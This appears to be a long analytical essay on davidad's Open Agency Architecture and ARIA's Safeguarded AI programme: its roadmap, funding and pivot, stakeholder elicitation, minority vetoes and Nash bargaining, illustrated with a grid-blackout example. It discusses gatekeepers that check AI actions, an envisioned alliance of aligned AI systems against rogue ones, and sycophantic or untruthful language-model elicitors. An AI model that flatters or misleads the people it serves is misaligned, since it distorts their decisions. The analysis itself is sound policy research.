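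The plan may also have run out of time. In 2022 davidad expected the work to take five to ten years, while the AI researcher Connor Leahy told him it would take 30 to 60. Davidad now thinks the method would already have to be ready to prevent someone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence, so even his own estimate may be too long. The model has no such deadline, because players who commit can wait as long as they choose.

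The larger change is in what people believe about the danger. In 2023 leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement, which Dalrymple quotes in the thesis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement gave no probability, so it isn't evidence that the signatories' estimates were close to the model's 50 per cent. davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. His own estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from the seventies in 2022 to under 5 per cent, mainly because he now expects many AI systems to be well aligned. His view is contested, and Amadori, for example, still thinks that a superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. But whether governments and companies would join depends more on what they believe about the risk than on who is right.

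Small changes in players' estimates of the accident risk have large effects in the model. If safe systems earn 16.9 per cent of unconstrained AI's profit, players who put the risk at 50 per cent will accept a route that takes up to 17 years. At 20 per cent they will accept only five years, and at 5 per cent less than one. Faster proofs could not plausibly shorten the route enough to make up for that drop.

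davidad has reached much the same conclusion. If everybody believed that the risk was 50 per cent or more, he says, coordination would be "very easy". As things stand, he calls a general slowdown a "dominated strategy" for many of the players, some of whom would be happier in a race than if everyone else slowed down with them. That last group is in Deadlock. His 2024 model does not go quite so far: with a 5 per cent risk and a ten-year route, it gives a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it also assumes that each racer wins half the time. A player that expected to win about two times in three would indeed prefer the race.

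As a further reason, davidad cites China's chip programme. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China was making a large effort to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that the effort can affect the decision even if it fails, as long as China's leaders have good reason to think it will succeed. A country that expects its position to improve has less to gain from an agreement that holds everyone back now. The model cannot represent this because its players are identical and their prospects never change.

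davidad does not regard any of this as permanent. A serious warning, caused by something other than human misuse, could convince people that they had been wrong to relax. Until then, he thinks the United States and China could still agree on something narrower, such as restricting their most capable models to vetted organisations. Both governments could sign that and go on competing, in the economy and in weapons, which makes it easier to accept than the OAA but also means that it would not end the acute risk period.

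## How the coalition was to be built and paid for, and what happened

davidad meant to win over the AI companies first and bring in governments later. His roadmap, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, runs from a few research projects in 2023 to an international consortium in 2029. Some of what he needed came quickly, including famous co-authors and £59 million of British public money. The companies' joint commitment, which he considered the critical step, apparently never came, and in 2026 he said that the international half of the plan was no longer feasible.

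### Four stages from 2023 to 2029

The dates assume that everything goes as fast as possible.

| Stage | Target date | Aim | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | July to September 2023 | Academic work and proofs of concept | A handful of projects small enough for interns |
| 2. First company projects | October to December 2023 | Companies start work in their own labs | Early results, and specific projects that suit each company and use a lot of computing power |
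| 3. Commitment by labs | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | Labs formally agree, together, to invest more in the OAA | Credibility, respected insiders, a manifesto, access to chief executives, a clear request and a bargaining mechanism |
| 4. International consortium | 2029, with planning from 2024 | The consortium builds the OAA | Not specified |

The most basic project in the first stage was a theory that would let scientists write very different kinds of model in one formal language. Other projects would train language models to write formal models and to guide the software that checks them. The first stage would also include a toy world-model based on the video game *Super Mario*, as a step towards modelling electricity grids.

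For the third stage, davidad thought the hard part would be finding people who were already working on the idea and had a strong reputation inside the companies. He thought a public position paper signed by "legendary names" would help persuade the others, and that somebody would have to introduce him to the chief executives. He also wanted the bargaining mechanism worked out by then, "a bit like the S-process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide grant money among applicants when its evaluators disagree. That seems sensible, since a company would want to know how much say it would have before committing.

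The commitment was fairly weak. The labs would agree to spend more on the OAA but not to stop anything else, so a company could keep its promise and go on racing with the rest of its budget. In the roadmap, the year-long pause that Kolly and Segerie thought necessary would come in the fourth stage at the earliest, and that is the only stage with no list of requirements. davidad explains only the stage's date, saying that the consortium had to be credible by 2029 so that people who want faster progress would not experience it as a slowdown.

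In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad and Segerie, published a roadmap for a prototype and explained why the labs would have to commit together. Formal modelling and proof would probably slow development. The delay would be welcome if every major lab accepted it, because it would leave more time for safety work, but if only some did, the others might find the burden too great and take a riskier path.

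Turan and colleagues proposed demonstrating the method on a small scale first. In the simplest version, the world-model would be a council of experts who write down the outcomes they expect from each option. Software would then collect people's preferences and search for a fair compromise. Institutions could use this for participatory budgeting or allocating grants, long before anyone had AI close to human level. Turan and colleagues wanted volunteers and academics from many countries to build it as open-source software, but they did not want to publish frontier capabilities the same way.

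### Apollo and the Space Station as models

davidad expected the OAA's parts to suit different labs, so he pictured a structure like the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. He thought a plan to perfect a single model would naturally end up more like the Manhattan Project. He didn't say which lab would do what, but MuZero came from DeepMind and GPT-4 from OpenAI, so a division of labour was easy to imagine.

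Apollo and the Space Station, his two favoured precedents, were organised differently. NASA set Apollo's goal and paid contractors to meet it, as part of a race with the Soviet Union. The Space Station is a partnership of governments, including those of the United States and Russia, which contribute their own modules and keep control of them. The Station is the closer model because the coalition's members are supposed to settle its aims together. But neither project had to prevent others from building rockets, and the coalition would have to enforce a comparable restriction.

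The argument that companies would cooperate because they have different strengths also looks weaker than it did. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning project in 2025 because it expected general-purpose frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. If one company's model can draft the world-model, search for proofs and train the policy, that company no longer needs its rivals' skills. It may still need their agreement, but then the coalition depends on politics alone, without the technical reason to cooperate that davidad had hoped for.

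### The cost of the world-model

Although davidad agreed that the world-model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, he said it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost* puts the machine alone at about €3 billion, citing CERN's 2009 guide, while EBSCO's *Large Hadron Collider* puts the project at about $10 billion. Even a budget of several billion would therefore be consistent with his claim.

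In the plan's favour, AI systems would do most of the reading. Kolly and Segerie describe the task as reviewing two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. Even the lower figure for the collider's cost would amount to €1,500 per paper. They also cite *Microsoft Flight Simulator* as evidence that people can already build very detailed models of the world, and suggest that AI systems will eventually write such programs quickly. However, the world-model has to be accurate in any respect that a dangerous plan might exploit, while a flight simulator only has to look right to a player.

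The reviewer who doubted the comparison was particularly worried about the amount of computing, and understood davidad to require formal verification of everything running on a computer.

Wages could also be a problem if auditing the model takes the thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of scientists that davidad suggested to The Cognitive Revolution. If each scientist cost €100,000 a year, 5,000 of them would cost €3 billion over six years, and 100,000 would cost that much in less than four months. His comparison with the collider is plausible at the low end of his staffing estimate, but at the high end wages would exceed even the $10 billion figure in about a year. The comparison would be more plausible if AI systems could do most of the checking, but the plan relies on people to do it because they have no other reason to trust the model.

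### What ARIA agreed to fund

davidad became a programme director at ARIA later in 2023, which gave him a budget without any help from the companies. The manifesto came in 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, describes a family of methods that combine a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, also became the programme's scientific director. These are the kind of names that davidad had wanted. But Safeguarded AI is only one member of the family, so a scientist could sign the paper without supporting davidad's plan, let alone an international consortium to carry it out.

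The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is roughly 2 per cent of the lower figure for the collider. The aim was to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that checks another AI system's behaviour against a world-model and a specification before letting that system act. Dalrymple planned to show this working in at least one narrow domain, and nobody at ARIA proposed using the money to build a model of the whole world. He hoped that a successful demonstration would produce the scientific consensus that his game-theoretic case for cooperation depends on.

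This order of events left very little time. If the demonstration had come at the end of 2027, the labs would have had at most a year to commit by the roadmap's final date of 2028, and governments would have had another year to form a consortium.

Most of the programme's research was to be open and spread over many teams, but the machine-learning work was to go to a single organisation because the abilities it developed could do serious harm in the wrong hands. In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA offered £18 million for this work to a non-profit in the UK. The organisation would need world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board whose only mission was to make sure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Dalrymple's first thesis had set a more exact test, that the expected benefits of AI to humanity and society must substantially exceed the risks.

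ARIA would not give the money directly to a university or a for-profit company. A leading AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit, lend it staff and fund it, but the two had to have separate boards and legal structures. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders and explain how they would make the organisation's non-profit status as permanent as possible. ARIA said it did not know which governance structure would be most robust. It offered to divide £1 million among up to five small teams, which would spend three and a half months working on that question and on a technical plan.

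This part of the programme was more like the Manhattan Project than the Space Station, because it put the most sensitive work in one secure organisation in one country. The organisation's board would have acted on humanity's behalf without representing any other government. There is a good case for that arrangement when dangerous research is at an early stage, but a foreign government would have had little reason to accept the board as a substitute for having its own representative.

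### The international steps

Dalrymple's first thesis contains a short section on international collaboration, which he added after publishing the original version. He wanted the programme to be the nucleus of a wider collaboration "pioneered by the UK". It lists four steps to explore during the programme itself:

- joint workshops
- extended research visits
- working groups that would meet regularly online
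- arrangements for sharing information with similar organisations abroad

All of these are useful, and ordinary research programmes do most of them, but none would commit a government or company to limiting what it builds.

ARIA was particularly interested in working with countries exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, the British security check on foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These include the United States but not China. This preference is unsurprising for a publicly funded British programme, but it left no obvious place in the planned collaboration for China, one of the two governments the coalition most needs.

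The machine-learning organisation was to do much of the remaining diplomacy. Both the April call and the call for full proposals from ARIA (2025) ask applicants how they would work with foreign AI safety institutes, counterpart organisations and the leading for-profit labs, and how they would avoid incentives to race. These questions are the ninth and last item in the list on organisation, after recruitment and office location. A new non-profit with £18 million would have had trouble answering them, since davidad and ARIA had not managed to.

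### The change of course

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, davidad explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable as a result, since ordinary commercial development would probably produce most of what the team was meant to build. As the application deadline approached, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

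ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools, which it intends to release as open-source software. This changed what it wanted from the AI companies. Under the 2023 roadmap, they were to invest in the OAA and eventually bind themselves to it. In the interview, davidad hopes they will use the tools to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily game. He calls this "a win-win", and it may well be, but a company can use the tools without promising anything in return.

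ARIA then changed the planned applications. It had intended to show that companies could deploy AI through a gatekeeper in settings such as energy and transport, at much lower risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. Its programme page now says that rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. This seriously weakens the case for the coalition as well as for the applications, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that go through it, and members can't make outsiders use one if the outsiders can download a dangerous model. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

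ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (April 2026) announced that davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years. He stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA normally appoints directors for three years, so the handover is weak evidence about what ARIA thought of his plan.

The revised thesis of May 2026 is better evidence. Ammann attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress, which davidad had also cited in the November interview, and to the fading prospect of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The second reason led the programme to concentrate on making society more resilient. The thesis doesn't explain why agreement became less likely, and davidad had not raised the matter in November. The new aim requires much less international cooperation, since verified software makes a water company harder to attack whether or not China has signed an agreement.

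### How far the roadmap got

Segerie later reviewed the agenda in a comment on the post he wrote with Kolly. He mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so the review dates from late 2024 at the earliest, and he seems to have written it before the pivot. He concluded that davidad was on schedule with the non-technical work but behind on the technical work, the reverse of what many people would have predicted.

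Segerie found the first stage largely unfinished. ARIA had hired a large team of mathematicians to develop the theory, but he knew of no *Super Mario* prototype and no new heuristics for the proof software. General improvements in language models had mostly solved the problem of training them to write formal models. He argued that somebody should have built the prototype if it was easy, and that people ought to know if it was hard. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such designs more often to policymakers. A reader who had spent half a year studying infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty behind the world-model, replied that he had asked Vanessa Kosoy about the *Super Mario* project and that neither of them could guess what it meant.

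In July 2026, davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that a document of several hundred pages on the theory would appear in September and that people had begun to implement it. So the first stage is under way, about three years late, but outsiders still have nothing to try.

The company projects in the second stage were supposed to get research started and to produce respected insiders who would argue for the OAA at the third stage. Segerie thought that ARIA's funding had made the second stage unnecessary, but a government grant could only get research started, not supply those insiders.

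He described the third stage as "almost here", citing ARIA's money and the manifesto. This seems too generous, because the manifesto was one of the things davidad needed to ask for a commitment, and ARIA is not an AI company. The third stage required several labs to agree together, and neither Segerie's review nor ARIA's programme documents record even one agreeing to invest in the OAA. The final date of 2028 has not passed, but ARIA is no longer working towards it.

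There is also no sign of the international consortium. Segerie wrote that international coordination was "an even bigger bottleneck" than he had thought, though he added that this was a problem for every other plan too. He said a "CERN for AI", the usual name for a shared international laboratory, was still outside what politicians would take seriously. He still considered davidad's plan the only one that could end the acute risk period using a very powerful AI, and do so somewhat democratically, but he thought it probably wouldn't happen in time.

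### davidad's present view

davidad has since gone further than Segerie. Everything he did from 2022 until 2025, he told The Cognitive Revolution, had the same premise. He and others would develop a safe method, and international coordination would then make sure that everybody with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent. "I don't think that's feasible anymore," he said. He meant politically, and still thinks that the technical method could work for narrow tasks whose specifications people can reliably audit.

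davidad still uses the word "coalition", but its members are now AI systems. He expects some rogue AI to appear regardless of what anyone does, along with a much larger number of well-aligned systems. Because the aligned systems would have similar goals, while each rogue system would have different ones, he thinks the aligned systems could form a far more powerful alliance. They would need a way to prove things to one another before they could rely on each other's work. He now sees the mathematical tools that ARIA is funding as a way to do this, to be used mainly by AI systems.

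Such an alliance could form without a treaty between governments or a ten-year wait. It requires most advanced AI to be well aligned, which davidad believes but many researchers doubt. The companies and governments that own the systems would also have to tolerate the alliance, since they can retrain the systems or switch them off. davidad accepts that armed forces will build very dangerous AI and would not want the kind of system he has in mind, because it would refuse to do what they most wanted.

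## How many stakeholders' aims become one policy

In his 2022 post, davidad outlined how the coalition's members would reach decisions, from a first list of topics to a vote on whether to switch the system on. He was fairly specific about what each step should produce but said much less about who would run it or who counts as a stakeholder. ARIA has since paid several teams to work on those gaps.

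### Setting a limit on blackouts

The electricity grid, one of the programme's intended applications, is a good example. ARIA (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, davidad argues that AI could respond to faults in milliseconds, but that "probably safe" isn't good enough for a grid.

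Suppose governments, power companies and residents' groups have to agree on how an AI system will run a grid that serves four regions. Extra reserve capacity makes blackouts rarer but raises bills. One region is at the end of a weak line, and in a crisis the cheapest way to save the rest of the grid is to cut that region off. The stakeholders disagree about how much yearly risk of a regional blackout to allow.

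| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Stakeholders' concerns | Topics open to negotiation | Representatives, with an AI recommender |
| Elicitation | Wishes in ordinary language | Formal specifications | Each stakeholder, through an AI service |
| Version control | Proposed edits | A record of approvals, deference and disagreement | Human reviewers |
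| Training | World-model and specifications, weighted in various ways | Several candidate policies | Presumably engineers |
| Bargaining | The value of each policy to each stakeholder | One policy, sometimes by lottery | An algorithm |
| Review | The chosen policy and a forecast without it | Reports | Not specified |
| Vote | Reports and voting weights | Approval or refusal | A weighted majority |

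In davidad's version, the agenda-setting system helps representatives decide which principles and outcomes are negotiable. Kolly and Segerie describe a recommender that also picks the next piece of the world to model and the next wish to formalise. Either way, the system has a lot of influence. If the agenda lists only an average risk limit for the whole grid, say 2 per cent a year, a policy can meet it with a 5 per cent risk in the weak region and 1 per cent in each of the others. The weak region's residents need a separate limit for each region, but a recommender that ranked topics by how many people raised them might never suggest it.

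Elicitors are language models that help each stakeholder turn a wish into a specification. "We can't lose power in winter" might become a rule that, each year, the chance of any region losing power for more than an hour must stay below 2 per cent. Other elicitors then look for situations that satisfy the rule but people would hate. One might propose cutting off a weak region for 59 minutes every evening, and its residents would then ask for a limit on total hours without power as well.

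davidad takes up the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replies that the best statements may turn out to be surprisingly short, and that at least three people have reviewed every one of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. That is encouraging about the volume of work. But Google's reviewers all work for one employer, whereas a power company and a residents' group may want different things from the same line.

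The elicitors could also mislead people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI in public deliberation but includes sycophancy, training bias and over-reliance among the challenges. A sycophantic elicitor might formalise whatever its user said first. davidad warns that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because the output is often untruthful. Few residents could understand that text without an expert they trusted.

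An elicitor can't work out the right limit from the grid's past behaviour either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, requires somebody other than the developer to set the acceptable failure rate before a system can pass or fail. A single percentage is probably also too crude. Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals for ARIA asks for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill. Such curves are common in nuclear energy and aviation. Residents might accept an hour's outage every year but refuse to risk a deadly week-long blackout more than once in a thousand years.

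The world-model and the specifications have separate version-control systems. The specifications depend on the model, so people have to revise them when it changes. If engineers add household batteries to the model, for example, it may be unclear whether a home running on its battery during a grid failure counts as blacked out. Approval of the old wording shouldn't carry over automatically, but davidad doesn't say who would check.

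Stakeholders could also use disagreements about facts as a bargaining tool. A guarantee has to hold in the model where the policy does worst, so a stakeholder who disliked a policy could insist on a model of winter storms so pessimistic that no affordable policy would pass. The others would want a right to reject that model, but a majority could use the same right to reject an accurate model it found inconvenient.

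The training process searches for policies that do well under different weightings of the specifications, while a verified simulator constructs ways each policy could go wrong. For the grid, training might produce a cheap policy with a 5 per cent risk in the weak region, an expensive one with a 1 per cent risk, and one in between. Stakeholders can choose only among trained policies, so they cannot vote for the middle option if the engineers never try the weighting that leads to it.

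A bargaining solver then estimates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that cannot be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off. If it needs a lottery, it uses public random numbers that anyone can verify. Because the solver relies on what stakeholders told their elicitors, a stakeholder may gain by exaggerating.

Before the vote, stakeholders can also test the policy by ordinary methods, such as having people try to make it misbehave. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad expects at least one stakeholder to want some understanding of how the network works, even with a proof. The reports that stakeholders then receive describe the policy and forecast a world without it. The forecast may matter more than the description, because almost any policy looks acceptable beside a predicted disaster, so whoever writes the forecast has a good deal of power.

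The weak region could still lose its earlier gains in the final vote. If the weighted majority disliked the solver's compromise, it could keep refusing to deploy until the others gave way. The delay would hurt the majority too, but probably less than it would hurt a region already having blackouts.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people from the future. These categories overlap. If a country's government, its largest power company and its main church all have seats, many of its citizens are represented three times, while citizens of a country with only a government seat are represented once. Giving every seat equal weight would also reward groups for splitting up.

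Future people can't talk to an elicitor, so somebody has to speak for them. A pension fund and an environmental charity could both claim to do so, and would probably disagree about how much to spend now on a grid that will last fifty years. Kolly and Segerie also ask how anyone would measure each stakeholder's gains and losses. A blackout costs a factory money and may kill a patient at home, and the solver needs a value for both.

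Even if everybody agreed on the list of stakeholders, they would still have to agree on how to weight them. Suppose the weak region has 10 per cent of the people and uses 4 per cent of the electricity. Its weight could reasonably be 10 per cent based on population, 4 per cent based on electricity use, or 25 per cent as one of four regions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such rules express different moral priorities. For high-stakes uses, it recommends that the rule may need to be justified by public participation or by institutions, as well as by good predictive performance.

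davidad would let experts and the public do different jobs, at least in early trials. In the comments on his post, he agrees that people should start with worlds much simpler than ours. Forecasters would model what each action leads to, and a broader group of stakeholders would say how much each outcome is worth to them. On the grid, engineers would estimate the risk and the price of reducing it, and residents would decide whether the reduction was worth paying for. This seems a sensible division, though it would not always be clean. Whether an evening without heating counts as a blackout is partly a technical question, and residents would have good reason to care about the answer.

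Davidad's candidates for high bargaining power in the full plan are citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. Citizens' assemblies bring together a representative sample of people and give them time to reason about a difficult question. According to *Habermolt* (2026), people often regard the results as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures. But voters can't remove an assembly that gets something badly wrong, as they can with elected representatives. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so a rule that reserved bargaining power for elected politicians would exclude a government that the coalition can hardly do without.

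### The powerful and everyone else

The procedure has to be acceptable both to the powerful decision-makers whose support makes the plan workable and to the many more people who will live with the results. davidad's test for a good strategy is only whether enough of the powerful would gain, and he wants the specifications to protect everyone else. In the comments on the 2022 post, he hopes the specifications will guarantee everyone a minimum, such as enough resources to keep at least their previous standard of living. His call for ARIA sets a broader aim, that the systems be "in service of humanity at large".

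The minimum allows a very unequal result. Suppose world income is 100, the coalition's members have 60 of it, and the plan raises the total to 300. If the members kept the whole gain, they would have 260 and everyone else would still have 40. Nobody would be poorer than before, but most people would probably call this unfair, especially if they had shared the risk of the system going wrong.

A formal specification that included the minimum would still give outsiders more assurance than an ordinary promise. Members could not obtain a valid certificate for a policy that failed to provide the minimum, and ignoring the certificate would be an open breach. But members write the specification, so they could leave the minimum out or define it narrowly, for example by measuring a region's standard of living without counting its evening power cuts.

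A democratic government could reply that its voters have authorised it to negotiate. This is a reasonable answer to those voters, but it gives little protection to a region that the national majority is willing to sacrifice. Companies have no such mandate, and neither governments nor companies have one from people in countries outside the coalition.

Public consultation would help only if the members had to take account of it. They could vote down even an excellent specification from a purely advisory assembly. The assembly would have a more convincing mandate if it could stop a deployment, or at least make the members bargain again. However, a government that expected an assembly to block the uses it most wanted might prefer competing in the race to being a member. Giving the public more power therefore makes the plan more legitimate but may drive a member away, and davidad gives no rule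 for deciding how much power the public should have.

Requiring members to explain their decisions publicly would be less of a burden on them. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes formally recording the accepted failure rate and the reasons for it, so that regulators could audit the record and affected people could contest it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting who set each safety limit and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations' views. Residents of the weak region could then find out who had agreed to a 5 per cent risk on their behalf, but they could get that decision changed only if a court or regulator had the power to act on their complaint.

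Even that would go well beyond current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for how it decides what risk to tolerate, because there was no evidence that the developer had asked the public what they would accept. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that many AI systems have no way to take in democratic input, and compares this to an extreme form of dictatorship.

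### ARIA's work on legitimacy

Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals offered £3.4 million, just under 6 per cent of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It covered ways to help people deliberate about safety specifications, and bargaining methods for differences they would never resolve. Other topics included how to govern the organisations developing the technology and how to share the economic benefits. ARIA set aside another £1 million for a later phase to evaluate the effects on society.

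The research was to be open because ARIA eventually wanted a platform on which many parties could check that AI systems complied with internationally agreed norms, and those parties would have little reason to trust tools they could not inspect. Most applicants had to do more than half of the work in the UK. This is a normal condition for a British funder, but it fits slightly awkwardly with research into what humanity at large would accept.

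Dalrymple's programme chose six teams.

| Lead | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Brill | University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences with methods from social choice theory |
| Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about what AI systems must and must not do |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | AI systems that obey the law |
| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute | Building a research field around formal models of society |
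| Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations | Using AI to help govern organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham and CISPA | Checking that AI is safe without exposing private information |

Ovadya's team designs public deliberations meant to produce formal safety specifications. Before the grant, he worked on *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), a framework for judging how democratically an organisation makes a given decision. The paper cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising pilots. Such a framework could distinguish a power company that surveys residents about blackouts from one that lets residents set the limit on them.

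This part of the programme survived ARIA's change of course. In the revised thesis, Ammann wants specifications that come close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". "On reflection" resembles davidad's condition that coalition members judge the plan as they would if well informed. Both phrases allow for people's mistakes, but they also require somebody to work out what other people would think under better conditions, and those people may well reject the answer.

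### A veto for minorities

Brill's team has published a method that could apply directly to the blackout limit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes how to decide which options a society should allow, leaving the final choice among them for later. One example is deciding what an autonomous grid may do without human approval. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. An option can be rejected because too few people accept it, because it falls too heavily on a minority, or because a clearly better one exists.

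Their preferred form of minority protection is the approval-weighted veto core. A group whose members all find an option unacceptable can block it if

g / a > 1 − b

where g is the size of the group, a is the number of people who accept the option, and b is the share of all the options that everyone in the group prefers to it. A small group can therefore block only the options it likes least, and a larger group can block more.

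Suppose 100 representatives consider five limits on the yearly risk of a regional blackout. Seventy want low bills, so they prefer the looser limits and accept every limit except the strictest. The other 30 come from places with weak power lines, so they prefer the stricter limits and accept only the two strictest. The proportional veto in the table replaces *a* with the total number of voters.

| Limit on yearly risk | Number who accept it | Simple majority | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
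|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5% | 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2% | 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1% | 100 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.1% | 30 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The 30 representatives prefer three of the five options to the 5 per cent limit, so to block it they need g / a to be above 0.4. Their ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43, which is just enough. With 28 seats they could not have blocked it, and with 16 they could not have blocked any of the limits that the majority accepts. Their protection depends on how many seats they have, which again raises Kolly and Segerie's question about weights.

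Dong and colleagues also combine the veto with a rule that if some option is acceptable to everyone, only options acceptable to everyone may pass. Here, only the 1 per cent limit would remain. The rule is attractive, but if everyone accepts one option, a single person's objection can eliminate any other.

The veto depends on which options are on the list, and this weakness matters for the OAA. If somebody added limits of 15, 20 and 30 per cent, the options the minority prefers to the 5 and 10 per cent limits would make up a smaller share of the list, and the minority could no longer block either limit with the veto alone. Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully and leave strategic behaviour for later research. But whoever controlled the list could defeat the veto even if every voter was honest. A coalition using the veto would need a rule about who may add options,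 and probably another about what counts as a serious option.

### Tests on people's judgements

Dong and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets. The most relevant contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 175 of these cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody.

In 50 of the 319 cases, or about one in six, majority rule still allowed answers that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto allowed an answer that fewer than half of the people accepted. The approval-weighted veto had neither problem in any of the five datasets. However, it often allowed answers that some people rejected even when there was one that everybody accepted, which is why Dong and colleagues add the further rule.

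Disagreement about medical priorities caused more trouble for majority rule. Dong and colleagues used a survey of 301 people on who should receive a donated kidney to build 60 cases, each with 100 possible recipients. In 37 of these cases, majority rule let through a choice that a minority could have blocked. A coalition that relied on majority votes might therefore override strong minority objections quite often, although the count of 37 depends on how the researchers turned people's stated priorities into approvals.

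The results for AI answers are encouraging, but an answer counted as acceptable unless somebody flagged it. The people judging the answers also had much less to lose than residents who might be without heating in January. The ratings and surveys can't show whether discussion would have brought people closer together or made the minority more determined.

A second paper from Brill's project, *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), analyses two methods of training language models on human preferences as if they were voting systems. The analysis is relevant here because the elicitors are language models. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the usual training approach assumes raters share an underlying view that their comparisons will reveal. It also reports conditions under which alignment methods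 provably violate desirable properties of collective decisions. An elicitor could therefore favour some views over others before the stakeholders begin to bargain, because of how its developer combined the raters' preferences.

The amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of voting rule. The blackout limit is one number for one grid, but a world-model covering much of science and society could need thousands of specifications, which would have to be revised whenever the model changed. No citizens' assembly could read them all. *Habermolt* describes a public platform that tries to save people's time by giving each person an AI agent that starts from their views and deliberates when they can't take part. This might help with routine revisions, but an agent that had misunderstood its user could approve many revisions before the user noticed.

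Institutions would also have to supervise such agents. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy. If this is right, the elected bodies that davidad suggests as high-power stakeholders would need considerable help to use that power well, probably from the companies whose systems they were supposed to govern.

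## The bargaining rule and its problems

Once the solver has estimated what each policy is worth to each stakeholder, it needs a rule for choosing among the policies. In his 2022 outline, davidad asked only for a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning one where no stakeholder could gain without another losing. This rules out very little. As Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a policy that serves one party and completely ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too.

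davidad proposed a more specific rule in August 2023, as his answer to problem 13 in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The system should accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and then look for "a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy". He had two reasons for wanting a fair rule. He thinks a pivotal process should come as close as possible to a Pareto improvement for all citizens, judged both by their own aims and by their well-being. Stakeholders, including engineers and governments, also have to be able to work together without hiding their goals.

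The rule gives a clear answer in small cases, but that answer depends mostly on weights that somebody has to set before the bargaining starts. The rule also gives stakeholders a reason to hide their goals.

### The formula

The random dictator is a lottery that picks one party and gives it the policy it likes best. The solver works out what each party would get from this lottery on average and uses the result as the disagreement point, from which it measures gains. If a policy is worth uᵢ to party i, and the lottery is worth dᵢ, the solver maximises

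(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

and considers only options that leave every party with at least dᵢ. Because the formula multiplies the gains, doubling one party's gain makes up for halving another's, but nothing makes up for reducing a party's gain to zero.

The mathematician John Nash put the rule forward in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He proved that, for two parties, it is the only rule with these four properties:

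- It never leaves an available improvement unused.
- It treats parties in identical positions identically.
- It gives the same answer whatever units each party uses to measure its own values.
- Its choice stays the same if somebody removes an option that it did not choose.

The third property means a party can't gain by multiplying all its numbers by ten. It also means the solver can't distinguish a gain of 2 that is a luxury for one party from a gain of 2 that another party needs to survive. davidad also wants the result to be fair in terms of well-being, which would require someone to make the comparison between parties that Nash's formula leaves out.

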